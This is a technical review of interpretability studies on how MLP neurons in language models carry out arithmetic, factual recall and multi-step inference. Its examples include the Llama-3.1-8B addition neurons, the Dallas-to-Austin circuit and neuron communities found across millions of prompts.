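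The neurons also don't behave identically across forms. For addition, 54 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, but only 20 to 25 per cent did for the other operations. Exact agreement is a strict test because a neuron can match several types. For any two forms, on average 75 per cent of the types that a neuron matched in either form were ones it matched in both.

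### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. The model does not use the clock algorithm here, although it represents the months in a circle at the token that names the month and could find the answer by moving halfway around.

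The model answered every question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, as in three months after August (8 + 3 = 11), but only 55 per cent of those whose sum was above 12. This is a first clue that the model may not be using a rotation, which would be equally easy in both cases because a circle has no starting point.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two numbers. Just before the MLP block of layer 18 (counting from 0), at the last token, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months between prompts without changing the other. Just after the block, they could no longer do this cleanly, but could swap the result. They found similar results for weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=". But the circle of months did not appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

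The best evidence that the model represents sums the same way in both tasks comes from copying results between them. If the representation is shared, copying the result of "6+8=" into any question about months should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. In the other direction, copying the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should make the model output 14. Such swaps produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month. Results of 9 and 21 both mean September, but copying them led to different numbers. When the model had answered a question about months wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The model therefore often adds correctly on these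 questions but fails to convert the sum into a month.

The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. The numbers did not match with Monday as 1, so Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 for the swaps. Another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation for this.

### A sum worked by remainders

The representation of 14 at layer 18 consists of several circles, none with a period of 12. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to find pairs of directions along which the residual vector gives the cosine and sine of the sum's angle. They found such pairs for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10, for example, represents the last digit, because 4, 14 and 24 are all at the same point on it.

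Each circle represents a remainder, and remainders can be added separately. For 6 + 8:

| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The circles could then select 14 if each one scores a candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, as in the small modular networks. The next table illustrates this with equal weights and is not a measurement of the model.

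| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 2.28 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 3.19 |

The long periods distinguish numbers that are far apart, and the short ones distinguish neighbours. Without period 2, the lead of 14 over 15 falls from 2.94 to 0.94. The table also suggests why the swaps into plain sums sometimes produced 114. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

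To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues changed the coordinates along the probes' directions. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so setting the coordinates to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked for months, weekdays and hours, although they trained the probes only on plain sums. But they had to make the new coordinates ten times as large as the original ones, and the intervention largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". These directions probably don't carry all the model's information about the sum.

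### Twenty-eight neurons

The same study then identified the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. The search for swappable results had given a subspace of 16 dimensions for plain sums, out of the residual stream's 4,096. For each neuron, Feucht and colleagues calculated the share of its writing weight's length that lies in this subspace:

write score = length of the part inside the subspace / total length

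A random vector would score about 0.06. They chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the layer, exceeded it. The same cutoff applied to the subspaces for the other tasks gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these neurons were among the 28.

The table shows the model's accuracy after three changes to layer 18. The questions in the three calendar and clock tasks stay within one cycle, such as 1 to 12 months.

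| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

So the 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to these tasks. They are only part of the adding circuit, since the other layers were intact throughout and accuracy was well above chance even with the 28 set to zero. When only the 28 were active, most of the extra errors in plain sums involved two large numbers, which suggests that the cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods.

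Each of the 28 neurons has an activation that rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and each writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons with different periods write in perpendicular directions. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 each write a vector in the plane of that circle, and these vectors add up to one that points approximately to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The same happens for periods 2, 10 and 20, each with its own remainder.

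When adding hours, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly use the gate to read one operand and the linear reading to read the other. Multiplying the two readings combines the operands, as the identities for adding angles require. For example, neuron 8887's gate responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its linear reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. For plain sums, both readings of every neuron respond to both operands. That may be because attention has already mixed the operands before they reach this layer, since the search could not separate them well there either.

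Two neurons, 1712 and 10297, handle parity. Their writing weights are almost identical within the subspace, but neuron 1712 always has a negative activation, so they write in opposite directions. Neuron 1712 responds when both operands are even, and neuron 10297 responds when one is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd. Setting only these two neurons to zero shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected from the calculation without period 2.

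### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number as a helix, which combines circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a component that grows steadily with the number. They propose that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm, but they did not establish which products the neurons compute. The analysis of the 28 neurons identifies part of this computation for one layer of one model.

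Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses cross-layer transcoders to trace 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describes two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When prompted to explain how it got the answer, the model output a description of the school method of carrying the 1, which did not appear in the attribution graph. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in other kinds of text that involve adding numbers with those last digits, which is consistent with Naganna and colleagues' results for neurons.

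Much of the apparent disagreement is about vocabulary. A rule about remainders or final digits repeats at regular intervals, so a neuron that follows it is also a periodic neuron:

| As a heuristic | As a periodic feature |
|---|---|
| The result is even | Period 2 |
| An operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | Period 5 |
| The sum ends in 5 | Period 10 |
| The result ends in 63 or 64 | Period 100 |

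Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are part of the mechanism and object only to treating them as all of it. In their study, the ten numbers that neuron 31.2919 promotes most all end in 63 or 64, including 164, 464 and 963. Anthropic's last-digit path corresponds to period 10, and its path for estimating the sum could rely on long periods or on a helix's steady component.

Not every heuristic is periodic. The ten numbers that neuron 31.9208 in Llama3-8B promotes most are 250 to 259, rather than evenly spaced numbers such as 150, 250 and 350. This neuron is in the last layer, while the periodic ones in Llama-3.1-8B are in layer 18. Middle layers may compute the sum on circles, and later layers may convert it into scores for particular numbers. To find out, someone would have to apply both methods to the same neurons in the same model.

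The two accounts conflict on whether the neurons work independently. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and its contribution would be correct even without the others. If the neurons instead add vectors on a circle, the right answer depends on their combination. For instance, if the right answer lies at 45°, one neuron can write at 0° and another at 90°. Each alone favours a wrong number, but their sum points to the right one. For the 28 neurons, the plots by Feucht and colleagues support the vector account.

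The number of neurons also suggests that the model approximates the identities for adding angles rather than using a lookup table. A table with one neuron for each pair of remainders on division by 5 would need 25 neurons. Neuron 8887 looks like one of these entries, for 0 + 1. But only six of the 28 Llama-3.1-8B neurons have period 5, and six separate entries would leave 19 pairs without an answer. The identities need four products, which eight gated neurons could compute exactly, two for each product, so six neurons could plausibly approximate them. This argument relies only on counting, though, and neurons below the cutoff may contribute.

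We can't tell from the models' mistakes whether they use an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but they trace those errors to weak support for the right answer rather than missing rules. An algorithm that adds angles imprecisely would fail in the same way.

The heuristic account is the only detailed explanation these studies offer for operations other than addition. Multiplying two numbers is not the same as adding their angles on these circles, and the sets of important neurons for two operations overlap by only 54 per cent on average. Some division neurons promote a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7, which looks much more like a collection of learned cases than a general method.

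A single answer may involve both kinds of mechanism. For questions about months, Llama-3.1-8B uses an addition mechanism that also handles hours and plain numbers. It is much less reliable at converting the sum into a month, with an accuracy of 100 per cent for sums up to 12, 68 per cent for sums from 13 to 24, and 31 per cent for sums from 25 to 36. It also does poorly when asked directly for the remainder after division by 12. The model may have learned that 14 goes with February without learning a rule that would work equally well for 30. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step, so the neurons responsible for it are still unknown.

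## How do MLP layers take part in multi-step inference?

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model can answer in one word, without writing "Texas" first. Understanding how a model recalls a single fact helps us find out whether it uses "Texas" as an intermediate step internally and what the MLP layers contribute.

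### Recalling one fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly, and described three steps:

1. At the last token of the subject ("Music"), the early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream.
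2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position read the subject's position and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

To test for added attributes, they projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position lowered the share by about 88 per cent of its value, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 per cent. Zeroing ten layers is drastic, so 88 per cent may be too high an estimate of the MLP layers' contribution, but the contrast with attention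 is more informative.

For the other two steps, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent, and blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The effect of blocking the subject peaked in later layers than the effect of blocking the other tokens, so information about the relation reaches the last position first.

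In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block wrote a vector whose top token was the answer for 68 per cent of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this share to 30 per cent. At the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than copy the top token there. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads the subject's vectors from early layers, the share fell by up to half, which is good evidence that attention uses what the MLP layers add.

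These models also store facts in their attention layers. For 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some attention head alone map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the key role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but finds that facts in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention. Qwen models, unlike GPT-2, have gated neurons, but the models differ in too many other ways for us to attribute this difference to the gates.

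### What could "Fact Finding" explain?

The three steps don't explain how the neurons turn a name into the right attributes. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out in *Fact Finding* (2023) for one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. No rule connects names to sports, so the model has to combine the parts of the name and look up the result. Michael Jordan played basketball, but Michael Phelps was a swimmer and Jordan Spieth is a golfer, so neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport.

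Five MLP layers taken from a pretrained language model, with no attention between them, looked up an athlete's sport from the sum of the name's tokens. Their output was a vector that represents the sport linearly, and this small model was right for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes. Attention therefore has to bring the parts of the name together, but the MLP layers can do the rest of the lookup.

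Nanda and colleagues could not explain the lookup neuron by neuron. They ruled out some simple hypotheses but judged that they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal. The theory of fact storage suggests a reason. If a layer stores its facts in superposition, every neuron contributes a little to the facts about many athletes, so no separate set of neurons stores the facts about Michael Jordan. Researchers have the same problem with the circuits for the Dallas question. They can identify neurons related to Texas, but they can't yet derive from the weights why "Dallas" activates them.

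### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Anthropic replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The answer therefore depends on which state the features represent, as expected if the model goes from city to state to capital.

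Those features belong to transcoders, but Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scoring each neuron with relevance patching. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They then hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

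| Group | Number of neurons | Layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The "Texas" group of neurons encodes the intermediate step, the state that Dallas is in. It is not sharply separated from the "Dallas" group, because one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The groups appear across the layers in roughly the expected order, with Dallas first and Austin last.

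Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying all its activations by a number between −4 and 4. On the Dallas question, this changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capital of a different state. They then multiplied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, by numbers from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same kind. For most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

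Both results make sense if the neurons add partial preferences, as they do in arithmetic. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) likewise describes factual recall as the sum of several independent mechanisms. In the following made-up example, the "Texas" neurons favour anything Texan and the "say a capital" neurons favour every capital equally:

| Answer | From "Texas" | From "say a capital" | Total | Total with "Texas" reversed | Total without "say a capital" |
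|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2 | 2 | **4** | 0 | 2 |
| Sacramento | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 0 |
| Houston | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Texas | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | **3** |

Neither the "Texas" group nor the "say a capital" group contains the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but their sum selects Austin. Reversing the "Texas" group makes some other capital the top prediction, and removing the "say a capital" group makes it Texas.

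The evidence for neuron 8079 is better than the evidence for the groups, because it covers 50 questions and the changes were mild. The group experiment covers one question, with a multiplier chosen separately for each group. A multiplier of −4 flips the sign of a neuron's activation and makes it four times as large, which may never happen on ordinary text. However, neuron 8079 belongs to the step from state to capital, so the only neuron-level evidence for the intermediate state is from two "Texas" neurons on one question. The roles of the other 234 neurons in the circuit are also unclear, because the selection favoured neurons that were easy to describe.

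### When the first step finishes too late

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose layer 10 contains the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and layer 8 contains the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model can answer a question about either fact, but it can't chain them, because "Texas" appears only after layer 10, when layer 8 has already run. Attention to other positions doesn't help, since layer 11 at a later token can read only layer 10's output at earlier tokens. To chain the facts, the model would need a second copy of the fact about Austin in layer 11 or above.

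In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models. Their questions came from Wikidata and had the same structure as the Dallas question, for example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it got both facts right when tested on them separately.

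To find when the intermediate answer appears, they copied the vector at the last token of the subject (here "Imagine") into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the vector represents. If the description named John Lennon, they counted the first step as done. They did the same for the final answer, Yoko Ono, at the last token of the question. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

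| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer found at the subject | 46% | 46% |
| Average layer where it first appears | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Final answer found at the last token | 74% | 40% |
| Average layer where it first appears | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In Llama 3 8B, the steps happen in the expected order, and the first step finishes three layers later when the model goes on to answer wrongly than when it answers correctly. This is the clearest case. The first step also finished later for wrong answers in three other models, sometimes by only a fraction of a layer, but slightly earlier in the remaining two. The method can also overstate what the model had worked out, because copying a vector into a second prompt puts it through more layers of processing.

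Biran and colleagues therefore tested the explanation directly with "back-patching". They recorded one token's vector after a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted that vector at an earlier layer. In the made-up example, they would take the vector for "Texas" after layer 10 and insert it before layer 8, so that layer 8 can add "Austin". Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and which of the two tokens they patched.

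This is fairly strong evidence that later layers often lack something that earlier ones have. The percentages are upper limits, though, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. Back-patching is also not yet a practical way to improve a model, because it would require picking the right pair in advance.

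The study also found that MLP and attention layers contributed differently at the last token than they did in GPT-2 XL. For correct answers in all six models, MLP layers wrote a vector whose top token was the prediction more often than attention layers did. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 18 per cent for MLP layers and 10 per cent for attention layers. These MLP outputs first appeared around layer 28 on average, long after the answer became detectable, so they may mostly strengthen an answer that other components have already computed.

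Attention may extract the final answer directly from the subject's position. In three of the six models, including Llama 3 8B, the final answer became detectable at the last token in a slightly earlier layer, on average, than the intermediate answer. The averages cover different questions, so this doesn't prove that the intermediate answer is unnecessary at the last token. But the pattern would make sense if the vector at "Dallas" first came to represent Texas and then acquired attributes of Texas, from which an attention head extracted "Austin".

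Small networks trained on artificial facts show the same order. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) examines transformers that first memorize their training examples and only much later begin to answer new two-step questions, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Biran and colleagues describe the resulting circuit as similar to the one they found in large models. Even after grokking, the networks failed on questions that combined facts they had seen only individually. The fixed order of layers would explain this, because training did not push the network to store a fact in the later layers as well if that fact never served as the second step. Reusing the same weights in several layers should help, because the later layers would then contain every fact that the earlier ones do.

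### Writing out the intermediate answer

A model avoids the problem if it first writes "Dallas is in Texas". The word "Texas" is then part of the input and is processed from the first layer. The early MLP layers can add the attributes of Texas at that token, and attention can extract "Austin" as it does for any single fact. The model needs only one copy of each fact, wherever it is stored. Back-patching has a similar effect because it returns a vector to earlier layers, but it requires a search for the right pair of source and target layers. Biran and colleagues expect that prompting a model to write out its steps would improve accuracy far more than back-patching.

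This explanation follows from the architecture, and the experiments on single facts make it plausible. To test it, someone could zero the early MLP layers only at the written word "Texas" and see whether the model still answers "Austin".

Extra tokens can help even if they contain no intermediate answer. Redwood Research tested recent models on two-step questions without written reasoning, and performance rose smoothly when the prompt included filler tokens or repeated the problem. These tokens give the model more positions to compute at but don't let it run more layers in sequence, so the gain must come from work it can do in parallel, such as attempting the same lookup at several positions. There is a small risk that the evaluation overstates the models' ability because some produced hidden reasoning that the service did not return.

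### How attention heads and neurons work together

Subject–verb agreement gives a simple view of how attention and MLP neurons cooperate. In "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to choose "have" over "has" because "secretaries" is plural. Arora and colleagues listed the most influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B at each token:

- At "secretaries", one of them is neuron 4140 in layer 17, which is active on plural nouns in several languages.
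- The same neuron is also influential at "near". A preposition has no plural, so attention has presumably copied the subject's number to that position.
- At "cars", the most influential neurons are mostly in the last few layers. Neuron 10537 in layer 29, for example, is active just before forms of the verb "be".

So the middle layers detect the subject's number, attention moves that information, and neurons in the last layers turn it into a preference for certain verbs. The list doesn't identify which attention heads move it.

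*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) traces both heads and neurons in protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard types. The models ESM-3 and ESM-C learn to fill in hidden amino acids. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, often with a few amino acids changed by evolution, so a model can fill in a hidden amino acid by finding the matching place in the other copy and using the amino acid there. Both models fill in the hidden amino acid correctly for about 99 per cent of exact repeats in natural proteins and 79 per cent of approximate ones.

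The circuit for approximate repeats in ESM-3 has three stages:

1. In the early layers, some heads attend to positions at a fixed distance, and neurons respond to particular amino acids or to groups of similar ones. One neuron responds to isoleucine and valine, which often replace each other in evolution.
2. In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the hidden position to the matching place in the other copy and promote the amino acid found there.
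3. In the last layers, MLP neurons adjust the prediction.

The neurons that respond to similar amino acids could explain how the model matches two segments that are not identical. If one copy has isoleucine where the other has valine, such a neuron is active in both, which gives the induction heads a shared feature to match. The attribution scores are consistent with this, because the raw input has very little direct influence on the induction heads, which depend instead on what earlier heads and MLP layers have computed. The induction heads also influence later MLP layers.

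Keeping about 3 per cent of the neurons in each of the circuit's MLP layers preserved most of the circuit's performance. Some of these neurons respond to repeated segments in general. They appear in about the same layers as the induction heads, but often lower the probability of the correct amino acid. They may serve to reduce the model's confidence, since a neuron in GPT-2 Small does this when text repeats. Pomerants and colleagues found that the last MLP layer as a whole seems to reduce confidence in the correct answer.

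The evidence for the three stages comes mainly from attribution scores averaged over large groups of components, and Pomerants and colleagues call the path plausible rather than proven. Finding a repeat is also a different task from chaining facts. In both tasks, though, some neurons prepare what an attention head needs to find the right position, and other neurons process what the head retrieves.

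### Inference or association?

A model could answer "Austin" without using Texas. Dallas and Austin often occur in the same texts, so the early MLP layers may add "Austin" to the attributes of "Dallas", and the word "capital" may then select it. The made-up table above would give the same totals if the Texan preferences came directly from "Dallas".

Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases by dropping any question for which the model gave the same answer without the first relation, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", or without the subject, as in "The spouse of the performer is". This left about 71,600 of 82,020 questions for Llama 3 8B. The filter catches an association that is strong enough to produce the answer alone, but misses a weaker one that decides the answer only in combination with the rest of the question.

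*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses a stricter test that excludes questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training text. Models could still answer some kinds of question, especially when the intermediate answer was a country, but did very poorly when it was a year. So models can combine facts internally without a direct association between subject and answer, but how well they do so depends heavily on the type of fact.

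Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they checked whether mentioning this song rather than something unrelated to Stevie Wonder strengthened the model's internal recall of him, and then whether stronger recall made the model use what it had learned about his mother. The evidence was substantial for the first step and weaker for the second, so a model may represent the intermediate answer and still get the final answer another way.

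Swapping the intermediate answer is the most direct test of whether the model uses it. If "Austin" came only from a direct association with "Dallas", replacing Texas with California would not produce "Sacramento". In Anthropic's experiment it did, which rules out a pure association for that question but doesn't establish how much of the original answer came through Texas. The direct association and the route through Texas can both add to the same token's score, and a strong intervention on one can outweigh the other.

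In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues report that models sometimes fail to recall the facts a question needs and take shortcut-like pathways instead. Strengthening this recall improved the models' reasoning. But the study relies on knowledge neurons, which may promote certain words rather than store facts, so the improvement could come from making the right words more likely, even if the model still doesn't perform the missing step.

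### Can recall and reasoning be separated?

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim that recall and reasoning use partly distinct components. They compared activations on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, then disabled the layers, heads and neurons that seemed specific to one type. Even if the components are partly distinct, damaging recall should also damage inference when the answer to a two-step question depends on recalling two facts.

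| Components disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate components would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. With 30 prompts of each type, a fall of 15 percentage points is only four or five answers. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experimental setup describes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper also places recall in early layers and reasoning in late ones, yet the layers consistently identified as specific to reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those for recall included 17, 19 and 25.

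The prompts are a more basic problem. A typical recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" A typical reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so the model doesn't have to recall either fact. The other reasoning prompts are puzzles about the grammar of unfamiliar languages. About a third of the neurons differed between the two types of prompt, but those neurons may simply respond to "if", to longer questions or to foreign words.

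Researchers could make a better comparison by asking the Dallas question twice in nearly the same words, once as it stands and once with both facts in the prompt. Neurons that matter only in the original version would be candidates for recalling the facts, and those that matter in both would be candidates for combining them.

### Longer chains

The circuits for Dallas and similar questions cover two steps and the choice of one word. Biran and colleagues expect questions with three or more steps to work similarly, but did not test any. Redwood Research reports that recent models can answer some three-step questions without writing out intermediate steps, but this result is behavioural, and the neurons responsible are unknown.

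Models solve harder problems by writing hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. Each token comes from one pass through the same layers, so enrichment and extraction probably happen many times. A long solution also requires the model to choose each step, keep track of a plan and notice mistakes, which the experiments on Dallas and John Lennon don't involve. The written steps don't reliably describe the mechanism, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 showed.

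Circuit size is another obstacle. If each token of a 1,000-token solution had a circuit as large as the one for "Austin", there would be about 257,000 neuron activations to explain, plus the connections between tokens. Arora and colleagues already consider the circuit for a single token too large for a person to interpret easily, and propose grouping neurons automatically.

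## Which groups of neurons recur across ordinary text?

Researchers found the circuits for "Austin", verb agreement and addition by choosing a behaviour and then looking for the neurons behind it. These studies don't show how many of a model's predictions on ordinary text depend on such small groups of neurons. Another approach is to search millions of texts for neurons that repeatedly matter together, and then work out what they do.

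Earlier searches of this kind grouped texts rather than neurons. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 tokens that a very small Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. They clustered these tokens by the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, assuming that similar gradients indicate similar mechanisms. One cluster contained numbers that continue a sequence, but most clusters involved predicting the same token each time. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used variants of this clustering and automatically built a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features for each cluster. They obtained thousands of circuits for Pythia-70M but left open how to evaluate them.

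In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) group the neurons themselves into what they call neuron communities and test each community on new text.

### From prompts to communities

Shilov and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from English Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. They added about half a million prompts from other sources, such as code and quiz questions. They scored every neuron at the last token of each prompt by the size of its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, or 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where a few neurons seemed to account for less of the prediction even on single prompts.

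As a check, they ranked the neurons in layer 18 on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 for plain sums included 17 of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found, and the top 40 for weekdays included 14 of the 15.

Shilov and colleagues next linked neurons that often made the top five on the same prompts. Two neurons that are each important on many prompts will often coincide by chance, so the team used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the number of coincidences is above the expected number. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 100,000 of the ten million prompts. If they are unrelated, they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they coincide on 1,300, the z-score is about 9.5.

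A link required a z-score of at least 8 and at least five coincidences. The second condition matters for rare neurons. Two unrelated neurons that each make the top five on 1,000 prompts coincide on 0.1 prompts on average, so three coincidences would give a z-score of about 9.

The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs, then divided the neurons into communities. It looks for the division with the highest total value, where

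value of a community = sum of its links' z-scores − γ × number of pairs of neurons in it

Six neurons form 15 pairs. If the pairs' z-scores average 100, counting missing links as zero, the group scores 15 × (100 − 64) = 540 with γ = 64. With γ = 128 it scores −420, so the algorithm would split it. No single value of γ suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues used six values from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

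Seventeen neurons ranked in the top five on more than 20 per cent of prompts. Shilov and colleagues call them "always on", although they define the term by how often a neuron is important, not how often it is active. They removed these neurons from the communities but left them running when testing whether a community was sufficient. The function of the 17 neurons is unclear, but they may write a constant that later layers need on any text.

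### Three tests

Attribution scores are only estimates, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. Each test covered some or all of the layers where the community has neurons. They measured the KL divergence between the original prediction and the new one.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL |
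|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

A community has to pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. Layer necessity guards against counting a community that merely cancels what other neurons in its layers write. Removing such a community changes the prediction, but the model might do just as well with all the neurons in those layers removed. In that case, keeping only the community would preserve the prediction even though the community doesn't explain it.

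The thresholds are fairly lenient. If there are only two possible tokens and the leading one falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the KL is 0.79, which counts as a changed prediction. A fall from 90 to 65 per cent gives 0.17 and still counts as preserved. A community can also pass each prompt in several ways. If it has neurons in six layers, the list of those layers contains 21 runs of neighbouring entries, and passing in any one run is enough.

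### Six neurons and the word "an"

One community promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7 per cent end in "an". So the community is specific to this word, but that doesn't show how often the model depends on it after "an". To measure this, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 other prompts that end in the article "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They intervened on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

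| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's original probability averaged 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. Setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions almost unchanged. The third row is more surprising, because only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were still running. However, the attention heads and the other 26 MLP layers ran normally, as did all the layers at earlier tokens. The six neurons are therefore sufficient only for what their own layers contribute at "an".

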